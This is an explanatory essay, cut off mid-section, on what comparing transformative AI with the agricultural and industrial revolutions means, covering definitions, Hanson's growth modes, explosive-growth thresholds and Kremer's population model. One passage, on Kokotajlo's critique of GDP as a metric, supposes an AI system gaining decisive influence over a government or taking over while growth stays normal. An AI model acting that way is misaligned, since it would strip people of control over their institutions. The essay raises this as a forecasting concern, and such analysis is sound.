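# What the agricultural and industrial revolutions measure when AI is compared with them

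## Where the comparison comes from and what it leaves open

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then ran the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers any AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." Researchers, career advisers and journalists have since made the same comparison, often without using the term. The comparison conveys an enormous change but gives no unit for measuring it, and two people who both accept it may have quite different things in mind.

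Karnofsky reached the comparison by asking what a funder should prioritize, given how many people a development could affect and how deeply. He proposed to start from the most significant developments in history and ask whether anything in a given field could match them. He expected the answer to be no for most fields. The agricultural and industrial revolutions came to his mind because he believed that both had brought about "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization." He thought AI might drive a third such change because new technologies and ideas, the products of human intelligence, had largely driven the first two. He cited no particular work for the claim about civilization, but in a footnote to the copy of the post on Open Philanthropy's site, he calls the view "relatively uncontroversial among people who have studied the matter." It is probably uncontroversial that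 both events mattered a great deal, but that leaves open how much change would be enough to match them.

Later in the same post, Karnofsky applies a different standard to the two revolutions. He responds to the objection that so extreme a prediction needs extreme evidence by saying that such events have happened before and that each one increased the pace of innovation and growth. One can test for a faster pace by comparing two growth rates, whereas judging whether the nature of civilization has changed for good requires looking at how people live, work and govern themselves, and asking whether the old arrangement could return.

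An event can meet either standard without meeting the other. If AI made surveillance so cheap and complete that no population could ever again remove its rulers, civilization would have changed permanently, even if the economy grew no faster than before. AI could also double economic growth for thirty years, after which growth fell back, without fundamentally changing the kinds of families, jobs and states people live in. Karnofsky mentions a leap in surveillance as a possible case of transformative AI, but says only that whether it counted would depend on what happened as a result.

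He also saw that his short definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a longer one that counts AI as transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a comparable transition. The second is that it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. The third is that AI could itself be the technology that drives a comparable transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

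The descriptions of AI as a scientist and of AI used for weapons or surveillance both refer back to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so they are just as vague as the short definition. Only the test of jobs and wages does not depend on a historical comparison, and it covers what AI systems can do at a given price, not what happens to the world afterwards. Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

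### How other writers have put it

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later wrote a short clarification, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, because, he reports, most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller. He attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far more modest change. To correct the impression, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, including life expectancy and war-making capacity, across recorded history. The charts show a much larger change after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. They are based on his long report *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which he presents as personal guesses and opinions, not as Open Philanthropy's position.

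Muehlhauser left the agricultural revolution off the charts because most of it happened before recorded history. The omission matters because, under Karnofsky's definition, AI qualifies if it matches either revolution. The bar is therefore the lower of the two, but the charts show only one. The two revolutions may also have had opposite effects on quality of life. Karnofsky later guessed on his blog, Cold Takes, that it fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture, whereas it has risen a great deal since the Industrial Revolution.

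The two Open Philanthropy texts also treat the Scientific Revolution differently. Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI include a speedup of science comparable to the one in the Scientific Revolution, while Muehlhauser lists that revolution among the events that the Industrial Revolution dwarfs. Both can be right if Karnofsky means the pace of discovery and Muehlhauser means how people fared. But a reader could not tell from the definition alone which of them to follow.

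Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, deliberately set a lower threshold for "transformative" AI. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, quotes Karnofsky's wording but calls change on that scale "revolutionary impacts". He uses "transformative" for an intermediate category, advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power." That definition mentions neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution. His introduction names the nuclear revolution "or even" the industrial one as historical parallels, and nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy but had little effect on how most people earn a living. Dafoe says a broader concept lets researchers join the wider conversation about AI, most of which concerns smaller effects, but acknowledges that it may draw their attention away from the largest ones.

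A year later, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American public opinion, returned to the higher bar but dropped the agricultural revolution as a benchmark. They describe transformative AI as systems whose long-term impacts may be "as profound as the industrial revolution." Adding "long-term" removes any suggestion that the change must be quick. The wording comes from a description of their research center at the end of the survey and plays no part in the analysis, so it would be unfair to rely on it heavily.

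In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare these definitions and find all of them ambiguous. Dafoe does not say what counts as radical. The definitions that name a revolution are more specific, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still find it unclear what being comparable to one would involve. They then propose three levels of transformation of their own.

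### The two revolutions in brief

The agricultural revolution, also called the Neolithic revolution, was the change from foraging to farming. Before it, people lived by hunting and gathering, and most groups moved with the seasons. From roughly 10,000 BCE, people in West Asia began to cultivate peas and cereals such as wheat and barley, and to herd sheep, goats, cattle and pigs. People elsewhere made the change independently, and archaeologists count at least eleven regions of origin across the Old World and the New. Farmers stayed near their fields, and in time their settlements grew into villages, towns and states.

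The Industrial Revolution was the change to mechanized production powered by fossil fuels. Historians usually place it in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, and it then spread to other countries. Before it, most people worked the land and got nearly all their power and heat from muscle, wind, running water and firewood. Afterward, a growing share of people made goods in factories, using machines increasingly driven by coal-burning steam engines.

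Writers use "Industrial Revolution" for different stretches of time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the British events to between the mid-18th and mid-19th centuries, but they also apply the name to the wider shift into continuing economic growth that resulted from them. The British episode lasted about a lifetime, while the wider shift may not have ended yet. A forecast that AI will match the British episode is therefore considerably more modest than a forecast that it will match the wider shift.

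### Growth, doubling times and the Malthusian economy

Much of the argument about the comparison is conducted in the language of economic growth, which needs four terms.

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation when economists compare years. It equals population times average output per person, so its growth comes from more people, more output per person, or both.

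The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises from one year to the next. Because each year's growth builds on the last, small differences in the rate add up to large differences in the result, and the doubling time makes this easier to see. If a quantity grows at a steady rate g, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

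T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When g is small, ln(1 + g) is close to g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 3% a year, this gives 70 / 3, or about 23.3 years, and the exact formula gives 23.4. At 0.1% a year, the doubling time is about 700 years. The shortcut is inaccurate at very high rates. A quantity that grows by 100% a year doubles in one year, but the shortcut gives 0.7 years.

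A Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, is one in which extra output leads to more people, so that income per person stays near its old level. If a better plough raises a valley's harvest by 10%, families eat better for a while and more children survive. As the population rises, each family has less land to work. The process stops when the valley holds about 10% more people, with income per person back near where it was before the plough.

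Economists often describe most of history before the 19th century in these terms, though they disagree about how strictly the model holds. Where it does hold, a major technical advance increases the population but leaves the standard of living about where it was. The arrival of farming would then be hard to miss in population figures but could be almost invisible in income per person.

### Level, rate and duration

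Two people who agree on what to measure can still mean different things by the size of a change. They may mean the change in level (how much higher the quantity is at the end than at the start), the change in rate (how much faster it grows), or the duration (how many years the change takes).

An economy that grows at 3% a year multiplies its output by ten in about 78 years. At 0.1% a year, that takes about 2,300 years. The total growth is the same in both cases, but the rate and the duration each differ by a factor of about thirty.

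The growth rate can also change well before the level of output is much different. If growth rose from 3% to 6% a year, the economy would be only about 3% larger after the first year than it would otherwise have been, but more than four times as large after fifty years. A single improvement, on the other hand, may permanently raise the level of output by half while raising the growth rate only briefly.

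People who compare AI with the revolutions often don't distinguish between how much output rises and how fast it grows. An essay in Time (2025) calls AI perhaps comparable to the Industrial Revolution, "but happening on a much faster timescale." The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, names both revolutions and suggests that an AI transformation might take decades or less, where the earlier ones took hundreds or thousands of years. These statements make sense if a revolution's size is the total rise in output, but if size is the rate of growth, calling AI comparable but much faster comes close to a contradiction. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to multiply its output by ten. To do so in ten years, it would have to grow at about 26% a year, which would be a far bigger event when measured by rate.

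Duration is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide when a revolution starts and ends. In a footnote to the clarification on Open Philanthropy's site, Muehlhauser explains that he does not necessarily expect AI's full impact within the next few decades, but that developments in those decades might more or less lock it in. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to arrive. This view is defensible, but it means AI could count as transformative long before the statistics showed anything unusual, which makes the claim very hard to check at the time. Dafoe observes that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them.

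### Five readings

The comparison can therefore mean at least five things, according to what one takes the two revolutions to have changed:

- Economic growth: AI would raise the growth rate of GWP by as large a step as farming or industry did.
- Population: AI would multiply the number of people the world can support, or add some other population that deserves to be counted alongside them.
- Energy capture: AI would bring a comparable rise in the energy that people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials, usually given in kilocalories per person per day.
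- Human welfare: AI would change how long, how freely and how comfortably people live by as much as the Industrial Revolution did, since the agricultural revolution may have made most lives worse.
- A whole way of life: AI would alter what people do all day, where they live and who holds power over them so thoroughly that they could not go back, whatever happened to the growth rate.

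## A jump in the rate of economic growth

If a revolution is a lasting rise in the growth rate of GWP, its size is the new rate divided by the old. GWP adds up goods and services at the prices people pay for them, so nobody has to decide how a longer life compares with a bigger harvest. Statistical agencies already publish GWP figures and economists already project them to 2100, so a claim about AI can be compared with ordinary growth forecasts and later checked against actual growth.

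This reading also makes the two revolutions comparable. Farming and industry changed very different parts of people's lives, but after each the world economy doubled much faster than before. Karnofsky relied on this when he answered the objection that his prediction was too extreme, arguing that if growth has jumped twice, a third jump would at least have precedent.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) set out to measure the two jumps. Hanson treats history as a short series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate.

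Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two, so Hanson started from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long multiplied existing population estimates by output per person, which he inferred from how fast the population was growing. Output per person stayed near subsistence for most of that time, so the early part of the series is nearly a population series. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE onward and replaced the earlier ones with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling about every 220,000 years. Hanson's model gives almost exactly that rate for foragers, so its whole foraging mode depends on a handful of guesses.

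He first fitted the 54 data points with a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Y is world output, t is time in years, each A is the size of one part of the economy at a starting date, and each T is that part's doubling time. At first, a slow-growing part with a large A makes up nearly all of output. A fast-growing part that starts tiny eventually overtakes it, and the whole economy then grows at about the faster rate.

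A sum of four exponential terms fit well, with an average error of 1.8%. Foragers doubled their output every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years. A mode with a 58-year doubling time took over in about 1730, and industry, with a 15-year doubling time, took over in 1903. Hanson had no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

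He therefore replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one thing substitutes for another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's output, y is the new mode's output, and the power a sets how sharp the transition is. With a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. Combined output grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. When a is large, that weight rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as soon as y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, y has to become enormously larger than x before the economy grows at the new mode's rate.

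Three growth modes were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The fitted power was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets this as farming replacing hunting, because the two competed for the same land and labor, and industry complementing farming, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

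These powers imply that the transition to industry took fewer years than the transition to farming but was much more gradual relative to how fast each could grow. The weight on farming rises from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, which is less than three doublings at farming's pace. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, which is nearly seventy doublings at industry's pace.

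Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster modes of growth did not start earlier is that a mode may be unable to begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. His equations contain no such threshold. David Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that every mode in these equations grows from the start, which implies that the beginnings of industry were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but took a long time to show.

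### The next mode

Hanson extrapolates by assuming that future transitions will resemble past ones in how much the economy grows between them and how much faster each new mode grows. He also adds an earlier mode for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. In the CES version, each new mode doubles between about 144 and 246 times as fast as the one before it. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by those factors gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

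The date is much harder to estimate. If industry multiplied world output by as much as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of the industrial part of the economy moves the date to 2067 or 2075, and using brain growth as the guide gives 2072 or 2120. Hanson gives the example of a mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. In his example, the economy grows within six years by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years, unless it reaches some limit first.

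The precision of the doubling time, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", comes from the choice of formula. With a sum of exponentials, the same method gives possible doubling times of 4 years, 1 year, about five weeks and under three weeks. The CES version fits the data only modestly better, with a total squared error 8.5% lower and the same number of free parameters. It did worse when Hanson tested both formulas using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

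Hanson's confidence has varied. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that at some point in the next century or so, the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch will take no more than five years. He adds that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

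### The tenfold and 30% thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, added a growth rate to his definition in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which forecasts when AI will arrive partly by comparing its computing needs with the brain's. She used only the Industrial Revolution as her benchmark. On her rough figures, growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so her definition requires AI to produce another tenfold rise. Daniel Kokotajlo's December 2020 critique, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes her as describing software that "causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever that would be profitable.

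With that assumption, the reading loses some of its main advantage. If governments kept a capable AI system out of most workplaces, the system could meet Cotra's definition while GWP kept growing at 3%, and nobody could tell from published statistics whether it had.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson restates Cotra's threshold as growth of about 20–30% a year. He himself drops the assumption about use and asks whether GWP will actually grow by more than 30% in a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition that requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster that halved output would not qualify.

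If the world economy grew 30% a year instead of 3%, it would double every 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) rather than every 23.4 years. After a decade it would be about fourteen times its starting size, whereas 3% growth would make it a third larger.

| Change | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming (Hanson, CES) | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 246 times |
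| Farming to industry (Hanson, CES) | 909 years | 6.3 years | about 144 times |
| Farming to industry (Hanson, sum of exponentials) | 860 years | 15 years | about 57 times |
| Growth of 3% to 20% a year | 23.4 years | 3.8 years | about 6 times |
| Growth of 3% to 30% a year | 23.4 years | 2.6 years | about 9 times |

A jump to 30% annual growth is small by Hanson's measure. The speed-up from farming to industry in his CES version is sixteen times as large. For AI to match it from today's starting point, the world economy would have to double about every eight and a half weeks, or grow roughly seventyfold in a year.

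Part of the gap arises because each author measures growth up to a different point. Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11.6% a year, is what industry would eventually reach by itself. The world as a whole has never grown that fast. Cotra stops at 1850, when growth was still rising. Measuring from 0.1% to the modern 3% would give a thirtyfold rise, and another thirtyfold rise would bring growth to 90% a year.

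All these authors measure a jump as a ratio. Industrialization added about three percentage points to annual growth, and adding three more would take the world to 6%, far below Cotra's threshold. One reason to prefer ratios is that farming raised growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it looks like a large event only when measured as a ratio. But whoever sets the threshold still has to choose between ratios and percentage points, because the historical record doesn't settle which to use.

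### Whether AI could reach the threshold

World growth shows no sign of such a jump so far. The International Monetary Fund forecast in October 2026 that the world economy would grow by 3.1% that year, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF says AI has helped offset an energy shock, but mainly through investment in infrastructure. Building a data center adds to GWP even if the systems inside never do much useful work. The IMF also lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to growth.

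None of this counts strongly against Davidson, whose argument concerns AI that can replace human labor very widely. He starts from a feedback loop found in many models of long-run growth. More output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year per person. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would supply the ideas that raise output further.

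The loop can accelerate because any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling the workers and machines roughly doubles output, and doubling the stock of technology as well more than doubles it. Whether growth then speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on whether a few tasks that nobody can automate hold back the rest. Davidson considers both problems and calls explosive growth plausible but far from certain. In a summary on Open Philanthropy's site, he gives at least a 10% probability that AI will cause it this century, and at least a 25% probability that the world economy will be doubling only about every fifty years by 2100.

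When Davidson wrote, most economists would have thought even 10% growth high. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year to 2100. Davidson observes that the survey included a reminder of growth in the 20th century, but no mention of earlier acceleration or advanced AI and no questions about outcomes the experts considered unlikely. So it is better evidence of what economists expect by default than of what they would expect if AI could do most jobs.

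In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researchers Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy disagree about how much growth automation would bring. Besiroglu gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks that people now do. Clancy thinks growth will very likely pick up when AI spreads through the economy, but he gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, mostly nearer 10%. Faster progress in AI will not settle this disagreement by itself.

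The research organization RAND tried to put an upper bound on the gain by simulating two worlds. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI is fully autonomous and can completely replace human workers, and RAND assumes it is safe and successfully deployed. GDP grows faster in the second world, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. If the first world grew at 3.1% a year, the average gain would raise the second world's growth to about 7%, enough to double its economy in about ten years.

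Whether growth of 7% fits the comparison depends on what a forecaster means by it. That rate is far short of Cotra's or Davidson's threshold, but it would still add more percentage points to world growth than industrialization did, and few governments would be disappointed by it. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, tells Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that he is "very bullish" about productivity improving faster than people had thought. He could be right even if world growth never comes near 30%.

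The models that do reach 30% all extrapolate from relationships observed at growth rates of a few percent to conditions no economy has experienced. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives this as a reason against high confidence, even though it lays out several arguments for explosive growth. The same caution applies to an upper bound like RAND's, which also comes from simulating an economy nobody has seen.

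### How much two jumps can show

World history contains at most two jumps in growth, and Hanson had to add brain size to get a third ratio. Two earlier events would not normally be enough to predict the size of the next. Karnofsky concedes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern in timing or speed, though he still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Davidson draws a weaker conclusion, that because growth has risen before, we should not rule out another rise. Two cases are enough to support Davidson's conclusion, but not a forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks.

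There may also have been no distinct jumps to count. Roodman fits the same long record with a smoothly accelerating curve, on which the two revolutions are only "gentle undulations". But extrapolating such curves has a poor record. The research group AI Impacts calculates in *Historical economic growth trends* that the trend from 1300 to 1950 pointed to infinite output in the later 20th century.

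A further problem with Hanson's preferred model is that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020, more than 150 years after most historians end the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Hanson accepted that, taken literally, this means much of the modern non-farming economy still belongs to the old mode. He looked for activities that were growing at the new rate long before the whole economy was, and found one in science, where the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. He suggests that the new mode may be a scientific way of creating and spreading knowledge, but calls the evidence weak. Timing is also the least reliable part of his model, which gave a date of about 2060 when it was fitted only to data up to 1900.

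If industry is still only halfway to its full speed, as the late date implies, world growth has a long way to rise before any new mode begins. AI that raised growth to 11% a year would nearly quadruple today's rate, but in Hanson's model that might only complete the Industrial Revolution. The model has not predicted growth well since he published it. His fitted values imply world growth of nearly 6% by 2026, about twice the IMF's forecast, although the two measure output slightly differently.

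Another piece by Kokotajlo, for AI Impacts, bears on whether the two revolutions began in the same way. He was testing the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow AI takeoff, under which world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo asked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. He found two cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BCE, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other case, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, is less certain because the earlier records are sparse, but it coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

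The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, because slower doublings led up to each faster one. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the transition to industry was smooth while the transition to farming was abrupt, but the agreement is hardly independent confirmation, since Kokotajlo's figures also come mostly from De Long. An economy that went straight from 3% to 30% annual growth would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because it would double in 2.6 years without ever having doubled in 10.6. It would therefore resemble the arrival of farming in this respect more than the Industrial Revolution, which Cotra used to set the threshold.

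### What GDP misses, and when it moves

GDP is the national version of GWP, and both understate the value of new products. A rich person in 1800 could not buy antibiotics at any price. Once antibiotics existed, GDP counted what people spent on them, which was far less than they were worth to someone with an infected wound. When a product becomes very cheap, its share of the total can shrink even as people use much more of it. AI could do a lot of good, for instance through free medical advice, with little effect on measured growth.

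Missed improvement matters more for comparing distant centuries than for checking whether growth has passed a threshold. If statisticians missed one percentage point of real improvement every year for two hundred years, they would understate the total rise by a factor of about seven. For growth of 30% to be reported as 3%, they would have to miss 27 points every year. That could happen if AI's benefits were mostly free, but people would notice the growth in other ways.

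Kokotajlo objects that what matters is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could easily happen before growth speeds up. More capable AI would cause both, but they may require different capabilities and take different lengths of time. To accelerate the whole economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining decisive influence over a government might take only a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival states might also keep their best AI out of the market.

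Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose culture and values would spread furthest. One of the largest shifts of power on record was thus well under way while GWP, on the chart he uses, was still following its ancient trend. Growth really picked up only around 1850.

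One reply in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo agrees in the comments that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better signal than GWP, since growth will probably accelerate in a few places first, but he thinks most of his argument survives the change. Another objection is that there are many more ways to make money from AI than to seize power with it, so growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and he thinks that by then AI may well be able to do at least one of the dangerous ones. He concedes that the market value of leading AI projects would give a better warning than GWP.

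Kokotajlo presents this as a possibility and warns against relying heavily on the historical analogy. His argument is strongest against people who treat ordinary growth figures as evidence that transformative AI must be far off. It is weaker against using growth to measure how large a revolution was, since growth can measure that accurately even if it rises late. But an AI takeover that left the economy growing at 3% would not register on this measure, and a forecaster who defines transformative AI by economic growth must either accept that or add a separate condition about power.

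## The number of people the world supports

Until about 1800, the world's population was a rough measure of its output, because extra output mostly went to supporting more people. The economist Charles Jones observes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) that for thousands of years technology improved and population grew a great deal, while the average standard of living seems to have risen very little. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) treats this pattern as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory.

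If that is right, population is the natural measure of the agricultural revolution. It is also the main quantity that anyone has tried to estimate back to 10,000 BCE. Even the GWP series that Roodman uses in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a post for Open Philanthropy, starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by an estimated subsistence income of $400 a year. Using population alone avoids having to guess income per person.

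### World population since 10,000 BCE

Much later work relies on a population series that the economist Michael Kremer compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 come almost entirely from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In the table below, the alternative figures for the first three dates come from the U.S. Census Bureau, and those for 1500 to 1900 come from other series that Kremer reprints.

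| Date | Kremer's figure (millions) | Other estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1–10 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 5–20 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 170–400 |
| 1500 | 425 | 427–510 |
| 1750 | 720 | 728–770 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,610–1,680 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | – |

On these figures, the population grew by a factor of 180 between 10,000 BCE and 1750, or about seven and a half doublings. It has since grown by a factor of about 11, to a little over 8 billion, or about three and a half doublings. By this measure, farming was a much bigger event than industry. The Census Bureau's range for 10,000 BCE gives a factor of 72 to 720 for the earlier period, and even 72 is well above 11.

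Growth rates also rank farming ahead of industry. Kremer estimates that population grew by an average of less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until 1 CE, and 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600. The first increase was at least fiftyfold. Growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, about thirty times the average rate from 1 CE to 1600. Industry ranks first only by the number of people added, which was more than 7 billion, compared with 716 million for farming. None of these comparisons separates the effect of farming from the effects of other developments before 1750, such as ironworking and long-distance trade.

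The early numbers are much less certain than the table suggests. For 4000 BCE, Kremer's main series has 7 million people, while a series by the ecologist Edward Deevey has 86.5 million. The Census Bureau lists a single estimate for each date it covers from 4000 to 500 BCE, and every one matches Kremer's. It gives no range for those dates only because its compilers had one estimate available for each. McEvedy and Jones themselves suggested that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

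The long-run series also do not confirm one another, because they share sources. Brad De Long used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output, and Hanson used De Long's estimates. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). A more recent series, Our World in Data's *Population* (2024), changes sources at 1800 and 1950, and Our World in Data warns that the data may show breaks at those dates. The 1800 change falls in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, where a reader would look for a change of slope.

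### Kremer's model

Kremer wanted to explain why population growth had sped up. He combined Malthus's view that the level of technology limits population with the view of the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it.

He starts with an economy whose land is fixed. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the population p:

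Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is total output divided by the population p, or A / p^(1−α). It rises as technology A improves and falls as the population grows.

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until output per person is back at its old level. For that to happen, p^(1−α) has to rise in proportion to A, which means that:

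growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Kremer takes one-third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. With that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The gain exceeds 1% because the added people work the land too.

Now suppose that each person has the same chance of finding an idea in a given year, and that each idea improves technology by the same percentage. Twice as many people then produce twice the rate of improvement. With g for the average contribution per person:

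growth rate of A = g · p

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the result Kremer was after:

growth rate of p = k · p, where k = g / (1 − α)

Under exponential growth, the percentage rate stays fixed as the population rises. Here it doubles whenever the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … never exceeds 2,000, so the population would double infinitely many times within 2,000 years. That is hyperbolic growth, and the exact solution has the same property:

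p(t) = p₀ / (1 − k · p₀ · t)

Here p₀ is the starting population and t is the number of years since the start. When t = 1 / (k · p₀), the denominator reaches zero and the population becomes infinite.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were presumably joking about the date. Under weaker versions of Kremer's assumptions, population still reaches infinity, but later. If each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth is still hyperbolic.

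### Two tests of the model

Kremer first compared the population at the start of each period with its growth rate over that period, from a million years ago to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and growth was near zero when population was near zero, as the model predicts. He got similar results from three alternative population series.

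This fit depends little on early farming, because even a large proportional error in a growth rate of a few hundredths of a percent is tiny in absolute terms. At 0.52% per billion people, the 5 million people alive in 5000 BCE should have increased by about 0.0026% a year. In Kremer's table, they increased thirteen times as fast over the next thousand years. Growth was nineteen times the predicted rate in the following millennium and nine times in the one after that. These figures are highly speculative, but taken at face value they make early farming look more like a jump than part of the same curve. Kremer found some sign of higher baseline growth before 200 BCE and suggested that the settlement of new land or biological evolution might explain it.

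His second test uses geography. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area, the larger ones should have pulled ahead.

By 1500, among five regions long isolated from one another, those that had started with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometer. The Americas had about 0.36, along with farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had about 0.026, all hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that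 if technology were unrelated to initial population, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order.

Five regions is a small sample, and a larger landmass also offers more wild species to domesticate. The model predicts exact densities less well. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needs a value of k about six times the one from his first test, and even then the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. The ranking is still decent evidence that more people meant more ideas, but it can't show that world growth was smooth. The same ranking could have arisen if larger regions discovered farming sooner and their populations jumped when they did.

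### Smooth acceleration or separate steps

Roodman applies Kremer's idea to GWP and lets the data determine how strongly growth responds to size:

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B

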